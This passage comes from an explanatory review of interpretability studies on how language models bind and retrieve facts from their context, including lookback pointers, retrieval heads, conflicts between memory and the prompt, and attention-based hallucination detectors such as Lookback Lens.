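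These tests cover only templated stories with few entities, and only questions the model answers correctly, so we can't tell from them which step fails when a model names the wrong drink. Prakash and colleagues also tried some of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories. The pointer patch worked there in layers 33 to 51, almost the same range as before, but the directions that held the pointer were very different. The same mechanism may therefore use different parts of the vector in different kinds of text.

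### When one character can see another

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that Llama-3-70B handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about what Bob can see. One copy of the ID stays in that sentence as the address, and another goes to the question as the pointer.

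To test this, they patched in vectors from a run in which the visibility was reversed. Patching the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch alone changed the answer, but patching both together did. This makes sense if patching only one side leaves the pointer and address mismatched.

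They are less certain about the payload, which they think is the ordering ID of the character Bob observes. That ID would let the model find what Carla did, but stories with only two characters can't establish that it is the payload. They couldn't test this with three characters because none of their models reliably answered questions involving visibility in those stories.

### When position is not enough

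An ordering ID works well for two drinks, but a model may have to track many more facts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 3 to 20 groups of bound words and found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, where models depend more on two other mechanisms.

The lexical mechanism retrieves a fact by name. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "What does Tim love?", the vector at "tea" can hold "Tim" as its address, because "Tim" comes earlier. The final position can then attend to the word with that address, wherever it is in the list.

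This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", so the causal mask prevents the vector at "Tim" from holding anything about tea. The reflexive mechanism instead copies a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there and then to the final position, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

To tell the three mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In one example, the original prompt has Ann loving ale, Joe loving jam, Pete loving pie and Tim loving tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the final position from the model's run on the second prompt into its run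 on the original.

| What the copied vector contains | Predicted answer in the original run |
|---|---|
| The position "second" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but were close to the position the patch indicated. The positional signal had apparently spread over neighbouring groups.

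Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks and two of them on ten tasks. They also found that vectors from groups in the middle of a list are harder to sort by position than vectors from either end, and that this gets worse as lists get longer.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might contain the word itself rather than a pointer to it. They therefore changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't appear in the original text. The model didn't answer "cod" after this patch, but it did when they patched the next layer instead. In the earlier layer, the vector held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text. One layer later, it held the word itself.

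They then tried to predict the model's answers by adding up the three signals. The score of group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also supports neighbouring groups. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The curve's width $\sigma$ and the weights of the lexical and reflexive terms vary with the position in the list.

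Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted this formula to patched runs of Gemma 2 2B on a list of 20 musicians, each with a genre and an instrument. They measured its similarity to the model's probabilities as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. The columns give results for questions that ask for the first, middle or last word in a group.

| Formula | First word | Middle word | Last word |
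|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for exact position alone. Exact position does worse than giving every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one group while the model spreads its probability across groups. The reflexive signal matters most for the first word in a group, where the lexical mechanism can't work, and the lexical signal matters most for the last word.

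The 20% figure comes from patches designed to make the mechanisms disagree, so it doesn't mean that the model gets 80% of questions about the middle of a list wrong. In an ordinary prompt, the mechanisms point to the same group, and the more precise lexical and reflexive signals can correct an imprecise positional signal. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other signals, the model consistently gave the answer that both supported.

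This correction may fail in longer texts. The lexical signal weakened when the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. A model might then confuse a fact with one of its neighbours. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts, but they did not show that it causes those errors.

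Models vary widely in how many facts they can keep apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 29 small open models lists of names and tasks, then asked for one person's task. They measured the list length at which a model's accuracy had fallen at least halfway from its one-pair level to chance. This length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list in that test. Larger models don't always do better: Pythia stayed between 3 and 6 pairs as it grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The test measures recall, not the models' internal workings, so we can't say whether vague positional signals caused the failures.

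### What happens when a fact changes

In the examples so far, each fact has stayed true until the end of the text. Oh and Demberg studied facts that change partway through. In one of their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction to swap the contents of R and S follows, and then a question about what Box R contains.

A model could rewrite its record of the boxes as soon as it processes the swap, or it could leave the original bindings as they are and redirect the pointer when the question arrives. In the second case, a question about Box R would use Box S's binding ID, which leads to the sock in its original sentence.

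Oh and Demberg's results support redirection. Information about the sock travelled from its original mention to the final position without passing through the updated box. In Gemma 2 9B, patching the full stop after the swap instruction affected only the box the question was about, whereas patching the final position had a stronger effect for every box. If the model had rewritten the whole record after the swap, patching the full stop should have carried over the new contents of all three boxes.

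Gemma 2 9B still chose the right object 89% of the time when only 38 of its 672 attention heads kept their normal outputs and the outputs of the rest were replaced by averages. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%. One group of the 38 heads behaves like a pointer. Replacing the group's attention weights with those from a run with a different address made the model favour the object at that address in the original text.

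To test directly whether a query matches a key, Oh and Demberg estimated the direction that separates two binding IDs and shifted these heads' vectors along it. Shifting the query changed which binding ID received the most attention in 47% of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31%. Shifting both should restore the match, and the rate fell to 12%, close to the 6% for a random shift.

This is good evidence for pointer matching in Gemma 2 9B, but results for the other models were less clear. In Gemma 3 12B, shifting the query switched the most-attended ID in only 4% of cases, less often than a random shift did. In two Llama models, shifting the query had little effect, and the binding information seemed to be mainly in the keys. The estimated direction may have missed part of the signal. Most tests also used single swaps, so more complicated changes could work differently.

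Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used longer prompts with seven boxes, in which objects could enter a box, leave it or move to another. They trained linear classifiers on CodeLlama-13B's vector at the final position. The classifiers could tell with almost 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box that the question was about. They located objects across all seven boxes less than 30% of the time. The model seems to gather what it needs for one box when the question arrives, without keeping a full record of all of them. (A linear classifier can miss information that the model encodes in another way, so this isn't proof that no such record exists.)

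When the prompt puts a new object in a box, the model uses a circuit much like the lookback mechanism. When the prompt removes an object, the model instead marks the object's word with a tag that makes it less likely to name that object later, whichever box the question is about. This usually gives the right answer in the original dataset because each object is in only one box, so a removed object isn't in any of the others.

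Tang and colleagues predicted that the shortcut would fail in other situations and tested three of them. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out an object that was still in the box.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the prompt removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
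| The prompt removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Tang and colleagues then erased the tag in the cases that had gone wrong. In the best layer, this brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of cases for the hat and the pill, but for the peach it did so in only 24% of cases in CodeLlama and 50% in Llama. They think it worked less well for the peach because the model also has to work out which instruction came last, and erasing the tag doesn't help with that.

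## Why does a model miss or override a fact it was given?

Suppose a model reads the made-up story in which Northgate buys Beats Music and still answers "Apple". Its attention heads may never have fetched "Northgate" from the story. Or they may have fetched it, while other parts of the model added more support for "Apple", the owner the model learned in training. We can't tell these failures apart from the answer, so researchers study the heads that look back at the text. ("Looking back" has its general sense here.)

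### Heads that copy from a long text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads that fetch facts from long texts. In a test called needle in a haystack, they hid one sentence (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model about it. One needle said that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco. They checked by hand that the models couldn't answer the questions from memory.

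While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token the model writes. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

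Only about 3% to 6% of the heads passed this threshold in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. The heads' scores in a base model had a correlation above 0.8 with their scores in its further-trained versions. So training a model to handle longer texts or to chat seems to reuse heads it already had.

### What happens without these heads

A head with a high score might be active during copying without causing it. To test this, Wu and colleagues masked the retrieval heads, starting with the highest-scoring, and checked how the answers changed.

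The answers got worse as more heads were masked. With no heads masked, the model repeated the whole needle. With the strongest heads masked, it gave only part of it, such as the sandwich but not Dolores Park. With more heads masked, it lost access to the text and wrote a fluent but unsupported sentence, for example that the best thing to do is to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

Different heads copy different parts of the needle, which would explain the partial answers. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases. If the strongest heads are missing, the weaker ones can still retrieve fragments.

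When Wu and colleagues masked 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the test. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

They also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct about recent news articles, whose contents it couldn't have learned in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. Masking random heads had no significant effect. These drops are much smaller than the one on the needle test, so other heads may contribute more when the text and questions are realistic.

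Masking hurt the model's answers when it reasoned step by step, because it then has to keep returning to details in the question. Masking had little effect when the model answered directly from memory.

Models also fail when no heads are masked. In some failures, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. In others, the model made up an answer while these heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which heads often attend to when nothing else is relevant. Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval-head activity explains whether an answer is faithful to the text. This is partly true by definition, because a head counts as copying a needle token only if the model writes that token. The heads' attention patterns are better evidence because they don't depend on which word the model writes.

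### Which heads matter?

Later work confirms that models need a small group of heads to copy facts from long texts. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using random five-character passphrases as needles. Between 4.1% and 8.5% of their heads qualified as retrieval heads. In one model, masking all 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that masking 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images, severely impaired its retrieval of both text and images.

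Researchers agree less about which heads belong to the group. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, argue that a score based on exact copying misses heads that find a relevant passage without repeating its words. They instead measure how much attention each head pays from the question to the relevant documents:

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^*}\sum_{i \in q}\sum_{j \in d} A_h^{i \to j}$$

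$D^*$ is the set of relevant documents, and $A_h^{i \to j}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to document token $j$ in head $h$. Dividing by $|q|$, the number of tokens in the question, keeps long questions from raising the score.

Zhang and colleagues used 70 realistic examples to pick 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and only eight of these were among the 32 heads with the highest copying scores. Masking the heads they picked almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Masking the top copying heads did much less harm, which is surprising because the copying score is based on that test. One possible reason is that a model has to locate a passage before it can copy from it. If the heads that locate the passage are masked, the copying heads may not receive its location.

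Zhang and colleagues also used the attention heads they identified to pick relevant passages from texts of 90,000 tokens or more. On a test of long-term memory in chats, the ten passages that Llama-3.1-8B's heads ranked highest included 92% of the relevant ones. Giving the model only the top passages improved its answers by more than 10% compared with giving it the full text. Some of the model's heads can therefore locate evidence that the model fails to use when it reads the full text.

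The details of the test also affect which heads it identifies. Bayram compared two ways of scoring heads and found that the two sets overlapped by only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, the heads found with short inputs only partly matched those found with long ones. Masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens still lowered accuracy on inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, to 9.1% for text and zero for images.

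The heads also change from one word to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that an average of 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copy from the needle at each step of an answer, but 238 of its 1,024 heads do so at some point. They ran each step once to see which heads copied, then again with those heads masked. Masking those heads did far more damage than masking the same number from a fixed list. They found the same on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from the text, though there they identified heads by their attention to those facts instead of by exact copying.

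We should expect some of this difference, because the first run identifies the heads that are about to supply the next word, while heads on a fixed list may be idle at that moment. But the result shows that no short fixed list includes every head a model uses to retrieve facts.

*PeekKV* (2026) reports that retrieval heads matter most on tasks that mainly require recall, while on other tasks, other heads are also among the most important. The finding that a model relies mostly on about 5% of its heads therefore applies to copying from a text, not to every task involving one.

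Bayram also studied how these heads attend across thousands of tokens. The models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating parts of each query and key, some quickly as the position changes and others slowly. When Bayram zeroed the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 entries in the retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98%. The heads evidently rely on the slow entries, which can still be used to distinguish positions over long distances.

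### When memory competes with the text

A model can also ignore information in its prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with wrong capitals, and checked whether the model gave the capital stated in the prompt (London) or the one learned in training (Warsaw).

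The Pythia models, whose training text is public, gave the remembered answer more often for countries that appeared more often in that text. They were also less likely to answer with the city stated in the prompt if that city was common. For example, they were less likely to repeat Beijing from the prompt than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. A speculative explanation is that the models associate Beijing strongly with China.

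Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. This happened first for the most frequent countries, then for rarer ones as the models grew. But the largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and none of the models had learned to follow instructions, so we can't assume that the trend continues in current chat models.

To find out which heads favour which answer, Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution. For each head, they calculated

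$$d_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output and each $u$ is the direction that the model's final conversion uses to score that city. A positive result means that the head favours the stated answer, and a negative one means that it favours the remembered answer. They selected one head of each kind, which they call the in-context head and the memory head, and multiplied its value vectors by a constant.

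The strongest effect came from multiplying the memory head in Pythia 1.4B by −0.7:

| | Stated answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 43% |
| Memory head multiplied by −0.7 | 86.2% | 4% |

Multiplying a head's output by a negative factor reverses its contribution, which has a larger effect than removing the head. Suppose the memory head adds 4 to Warsaw's score, the in-context head adds 3 to London's, and nothing else affects the answer. The model then gives London a probability of 27%. Removing the memory head would raise this to 95%. Multiplying its output by −0.7 would subtract 2.8 from Warsaw's score and raise London's probability to 99.7%. The large effect in Pythia therefore shows that the head can control the answer, but not how much it contributes when the model runs unmodified.

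The other changes had smaller effects. Amplifying the in-context head raised the share of stated answers by 12 percentage points, and amplifying the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough to strengthen memory, because the MLPs store much of what the model has learned.

The memory head mostly promotes words related to geography, so it is also not a general switch between memory and text. When Yu and colleagues applied the same rescaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the model gave both the stated answer and the remembered answer less often, and other answers more often.

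### Fetched but not used

The prompts about capitals set up the conflict on purpose, but conflicts can also arise in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied contextual hallucinations in this setting, mainly in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It used responses that human annotators had checked and considered only cases where the documents were accurate.

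For each head, they measured how closely the text it attends to matches what the model writes. They took the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention from the head, averaged their last-layer vectors, and compared the average with the vector at the current token:

$$E_h = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I_h|}\sum_{j \in I_h} x_j,\; x_n\Big)$$

$I_h$ is the set of highly attended tokens, $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, and $x_n$ is the vector at the current token. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. This score was higher on average for faithful responses than for hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads, whose output-value circuits raise the logits of the tokens they read.

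Sun and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each MLP's update and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In later layers, the MLPs changed the predictions more in hallucinated responses. The researchers interpret this as the MLPs adding too much remembered knowledge. But this measure counts any change, including one that helps the model use the document, so it can't show on its own where the information came from.

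They then tested whether the heads had missed the relevant text or the model had lost the information afterwards. They divided the documents into short passages and found the one that received the highest average attention while the model was writing the false statement. GPT-4o judged that this passage contradicted the response in 77.5% of cases, so the heads had usually attended to the relevant text.

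This differs from the needle tests, in which the retrieval heads often attended to the first token when the model made up an answer. The difference may arise because a needle is hard to find in a long irrelevant text, while most of a retrieved document is relevant. However, a head can attend to the right passage without copying the right detail from it, so some of the 77.5% may still be failures to fetch the fact.

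To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and separately multiplied the outputs of five late MLPs by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to nearby heads and MLPs did. However, the test doesn't show that excessive MLP output causes ordinary hallucinations, because a tenfold increase is far outside the model's normal range.

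Sun and colleagues tested a milder, more informative intervention. They combined their two scores into a detector, also called ReDeEP. Whenever it detected a high risk of hallucination, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late MLPs. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses somewhat more truthful. The better of ReDeEP's two versions detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 across three Llama models on the annotated responses, only 0.02 to 0.04 above the best alternative.

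### Graphs and tables written out as text

A model may also have trouble with evidence that was not originally prose. To give a model a database of facts, developers usually write each fact as a short line of text, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001" for a film. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, May 2026) examined how Llama-2-7B-Chat answers questions from such lists, which always included the facts needed for the answer.

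They used "core" to mean the facts that connect the question to the right answer, and measured concentration as the average attention on the core minus the average attention on everything else. The median for simple film questions was 0.727. The two amounts add up to 1, so about 86% of the attention went to the core and 14% to the rest of the input.

They also measured grounding, the similarity between the model's vectors as it writes the answer and its vectors for the supporting facts. They split the answers at the median of each measure. The table shows the share of wrong answers, which they count as hallucinations.

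| Attention | Grounding | One-step film questions | Two-step film questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Strong | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Broad | Weak | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| Concentrated | Strong | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Concentrated | Weak | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

Li and colleagues argue that the model concentrates its attention on a shortcut and underuses the surrounding evidence. The results for two-step questions fit this account, since errors were much more common when attention was concentrated. The results for one-step questions fit it less well, since errors were most common when attention was broad and grounding was weak. The core also contains the right answer, so "shortcut" seems an odd term for attending to it. For tables, the model was wrong so often that its error rate varied little with either attention concentration or grounding.

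The difference on two-step questions might have another cause. Concentration adds up the attention on all core tokens, so it tends to be higher when more facts connect the question to the answer, and those questions may be harder. On its own, concentration barely predicted errors, with an AUROC of 0.55 for Llama-2 and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B. Grounding did a little better, at 0.63 for both models, and a classifier that used both measures reached 0.83 and 0.85.

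Li and colleagues attribute weak grounding to MLPs that rely on memory instead of the evidence provided. But the vectors they measured also contain the output of attention heads, and they didn't intervene on either the MLPs or the heads. Weak grounding could therefore mean that memory overrode the evidence or that the heads never retrieved it. Li and colleagues found similar differences between right and wrong answers in the newer Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so the pattern isn't limited to Llama-2.

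### When the text is wrong

Making models rely more on the text is not a complete fix for these failures, because the text can be false. For example, GPT-J should have relied less on the prompt when Hernandez and colleagues included the claim that the capital of England was Oslo.

The rescaled memory head has the same problem. After the change, Pythia agrees with the prompt much more often, including when the prompt says that Poland's capital is London. That is the right answer if the prompt is a story or a puzzle, and the model should also accept a user's correction of an outdated fact. But if the text comes from a web page where someone has planted false information to mislead the model, the model should keep its remembered answer. Yu and colleagues mention both kinds of use.

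Suppose a document and a model's memory disagree on 100 questions, and the document is right on 80 of them, memory on 15 and neither on 5. A model that always follows the document gets 80 right. To do better, it has to recognise some of the 15 cases where memory is right. If the document were right on only 15 questions and memory on 80, always following the document would get only 15 right.

Rescaling a head by a fixed amount can't account for whether the source is reliable, because it shifts the balance in the same direction either way. ReDeEP's intervention is more selective. It responds to signs that the model is underusing the document, but it doesn't check whether the document is correct. If the document is false, the intervention could weaken the MLPs that supply the right answer.

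## Can attention to the source text reveal a hallucination?

Suppose a model summarises the Northgate story and wrongly writes that Sony bought Beats Music. Its attention heads may have put less weight on the story than usual while it generated that name. If so, a program could flag the mistake from the attention weights, which the model computes anyway, without checking any facts.

Chuang and colleagues hypothesised that contextual hallucinations are related to how much a model attends to the supplied text compared with the words it has already generated. They built a detector called Lookback Lens on this idea. In this section, "lookback" refers to the ratio they use for this comparison, not to attribute extraction or the lookback mechanism with its pointers and addresses.

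### Computing the lookback ratio

Each time the model generates a token, every attention head divides its attention between the source text and the tokens generated so far. Let $S$ be the total attention on the $N$ source tokens and $G$ the total on the $M$ generated tokens. The lookback ratio of the head at that step is

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{S/N}{S/N + G/M}$$

Suppose 100 source tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and 20 generated tokens share the other 0.4. The average attention per token is 0.006 for the source and 0.02 for the generated text, so the lookback ratio is 0.006 / 0.026, or about 0.23. The head gives most of its attention to the source, but the ratio is low because the average generated token gets more than three times as much attention as the average source token.

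The lookback ratio uses average attention per token because total attention depends heavily on length. With a 100-token source, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens would give the source 83% of its attention after 20 generated tokens and 33% after 200. Its lookback ratio would be 0.5 in both cases.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of length, though. If the head in the first example keeps its 0.6 to 0.4 split while the response grows to 200 tokens, its ratio rises from 0.23 to 0.75. A head can also have a high ratio without retrieving anything useful. The first token of the prompt counts as part of the source, so a head with 0.9 of its attention on that token and 0.1 on the 20 generated tokens would have a ratio of 0.64.

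Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token has 1,024 ratios. To judge a span of text, Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over the tokens in the span and feeds the results to a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{supported}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_h w_h\,\overline{\mathrm{LR}}_h\Big)$$

This has the same form as SAT Probe, the detector based on attention to the subject, with one coefficient $w_h$ per head.

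### Labels for training

Chuang and colleagues took the classifier's examples of supported and unsupported text from Llama-2-7B-Chat's news summaries and answers to questions. The model received three documents with each question, and the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o compared every response with its source and marked the unsupported phrases.

They considered an existing dataset that contrasts true responses written by humans with false ones that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. They decided against it because a classifier could learn to recognise who wrote a response instead of whether the source supports it. In their own data, the same model wrote both kinds of response in the same way.

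The labels depend on GPT-4o. The human evaluators who checked 70 summaries saw its verdicts before agreeing or disagreeing, which may have raised the 97% agreement rate.

Chuang and colleagues trained and tested the detector in two ways. In the easier one, it classifies spans whose boundaries are already known, each either entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In the other, it classifies every window of eight tokens, and a window counts as unsupported if it overlaps a phrase marked as unsupported. Only the second is realistic while a model is writing, because nobody has marked the phrases yet.

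The known spans also make the task easier for a reason unrelated to attention to the source. An unsupported span is a phrase that GPT-4o marked, while a supported one can be a whole response. The ratio varies with the length of the text so far, so the classifier might partly detect a span's position and length. Comparing it with a classifier that uses only position and length would show how much this matters.

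### How well it detects hallucinations

Chuang and colleagues compared the lookback ratios with a classifier trained on the model's internal vectors from a single layer and with an entailment model from the company Vectara, which judges whether a response follows from its source. Vectara had trained the entailment model on about 731,000 examples. The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on answers to questions and for the entailment model, which needed no further training.

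| Detector | Known spans, answers | Known spans, summaries | Windows, answers | Windows, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Vectors from layer 28 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Entailment model | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The lookback ratios have their clearest advantage on windows from a task the detector wasn't trained on. They also scored higher than the vectors in the other direction, with training on summaries and testing on windows from answers, though their score was modest (0.66 against 0.59). On known spans the vectors were slightly better in that direction (0.85 against 0.82), so the ratios don't always transfer best.

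For windows from the same task, the vectors did much better than the ratios. But their score of 0.97 is odd because it is higher than their score on known spans, which should be easier. One possible explanation is that windows from the same response ended up in both the training and the test half. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so the test would then contain near copies of the training examples, which a classifier with thousands of inputs could exploit.

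Comparing one layer's vectors with ratios from 1,024 heads across all layers may put the vectors at a disadvantage. The doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026), also tests vectors from several layers. Joining the vectors of four layers gives the classifier 16,384 numbers, compared with 1,024 ratios, but it still scored only 0.59 on windows from the other task. Averaging the vectors of all 32 layers didn't help either. The ratios may transfer better because they leave out most of the information about a text's topic, which gives the classifier fewer task-specific features to rely on.

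Chuang and colleagues also applied the 7-billion-parameter model's classifier to the 13-billion-parameter version, which has 1,600 heads. Heads with the same number in the two models have no particular relation, so the researchers ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression to estimate the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The classifier could then use these estimates without new labels. It scored 0.81 on known spans from answers, compared with 0.93 for a classifier trained on the larger model. On windows, the scores were 0.62 and 0.64, respectively.

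### Choosing between continuations

A detector can also influence what the model writes. In Lookback Lens Guided Decoding, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each. The detector scores each one using the model's attention while generating it. The method adds the highest-scoring continuation to the response and repeats these steps until the response is complete.

The method has to compare continuations that are several tokens long. A model computes its attention before it chooses the next token, so every candidate for that token has the same attention weights. The weights differ between continuations only in later steps.

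Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on the news summaries and tested it on the question-answering data and on 1,000 articles from XSum, another summarisation dataset. The baseline always picks the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of correct responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | XSum summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Guided by vectors from layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% |
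| Guided by the entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% |
| Guided by lookback ratios | 58.6% | 74.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a 9.6% reduction in hallucination on XSum. This is a difference in percentage points, as the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The number of hallucinated summaries fell from 510 to 414, a relative reduction of 18.8%, and about 41% of the summaries still contained a hallucination.

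The vector-based classifier chose among eight samples in the same way and gained nothing on XSum, so sampling more text can't alone explain the improvement. The detector based on lookback ratios did about as well as the entailment model, with 1,000 training summaries instead of 731,000 examples. But GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the XSum results, so the detector could have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. All the scores come from single runs.

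The gains were smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model. According to Chuang, its accuracy on XSum rose from 52.9% to 56.1% with the smaller model's detector and to 57.9% with its own. A detector trained on the smaller model's summaries did not help the larger model answer questions, where accuracy went from 74.0% to 73.7%.

Guided decoding can't help if all eight continuations are wrong, and generating eight continuations to keep one is slow. Chuang and colleagues suggested that changing the attention directly might be faster. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* (2025) does this with a trained classifier that identifies attention patterns likely to produce a hallucination. The classifier's gradient shows how to redistribute the attention weights across heads.

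The formula for Lookback Lens shows what such a gradient means. A small change in one head's ratio changes the predicted probability $P$ by about

$$\Delta P \approx P(1-P)\,w_h\,\Delta\mathrm{LR}_h$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the head's coefficient is 2, raising its ratio by 0.1 raises $P$ by about 0.05. For a head with a negative coefficient, the edit lowers the ratio instead. Because the edit is designed to raise $P$, a higher $P$ is not evidence that the text has improved. Showing that requires checking the text itself. *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing* reports fewer hallucinations in summaries and in answers based on documents.

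### Heads that point in opposite directions

In the trained classifier, a high ratio predicts supported text for heads with positive coefficients but a hallucination for heads with negative ones. More attention to the source is therefore not always a good sign, although the original hypothesis suggests it should be.

Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on subsets of heads and tested it on known spans from the task it hadn't seen. It scored 0.85 on summaries and 0.82 on answers with all heads, and 0.83 and 0.81 with the 100 heads that had the largest coefficients, positive or negative. The scores fell to 0.75 and 0.74 with only the 100 most positive heads, and to 0.74 and 0.73 with only the 100 most negative, so the detector needs both kinds. The researchers conjecture that positive heads ground the response in the source and that negative heads keep it consistent with what the model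 has already written.

A head's coefficient isn't a reliable guide to what the head does, because heads are correlated and a regression may use one to correct for another. But the signs of the coefficients do explain why averaging over all heads is a poor idea. Suppose one head has a ratio of 0.7 on supported text and 0.3 on hallucinations, and another has the reverse. Together they separate the two cases perfectly, but their average is 0.5 in both.

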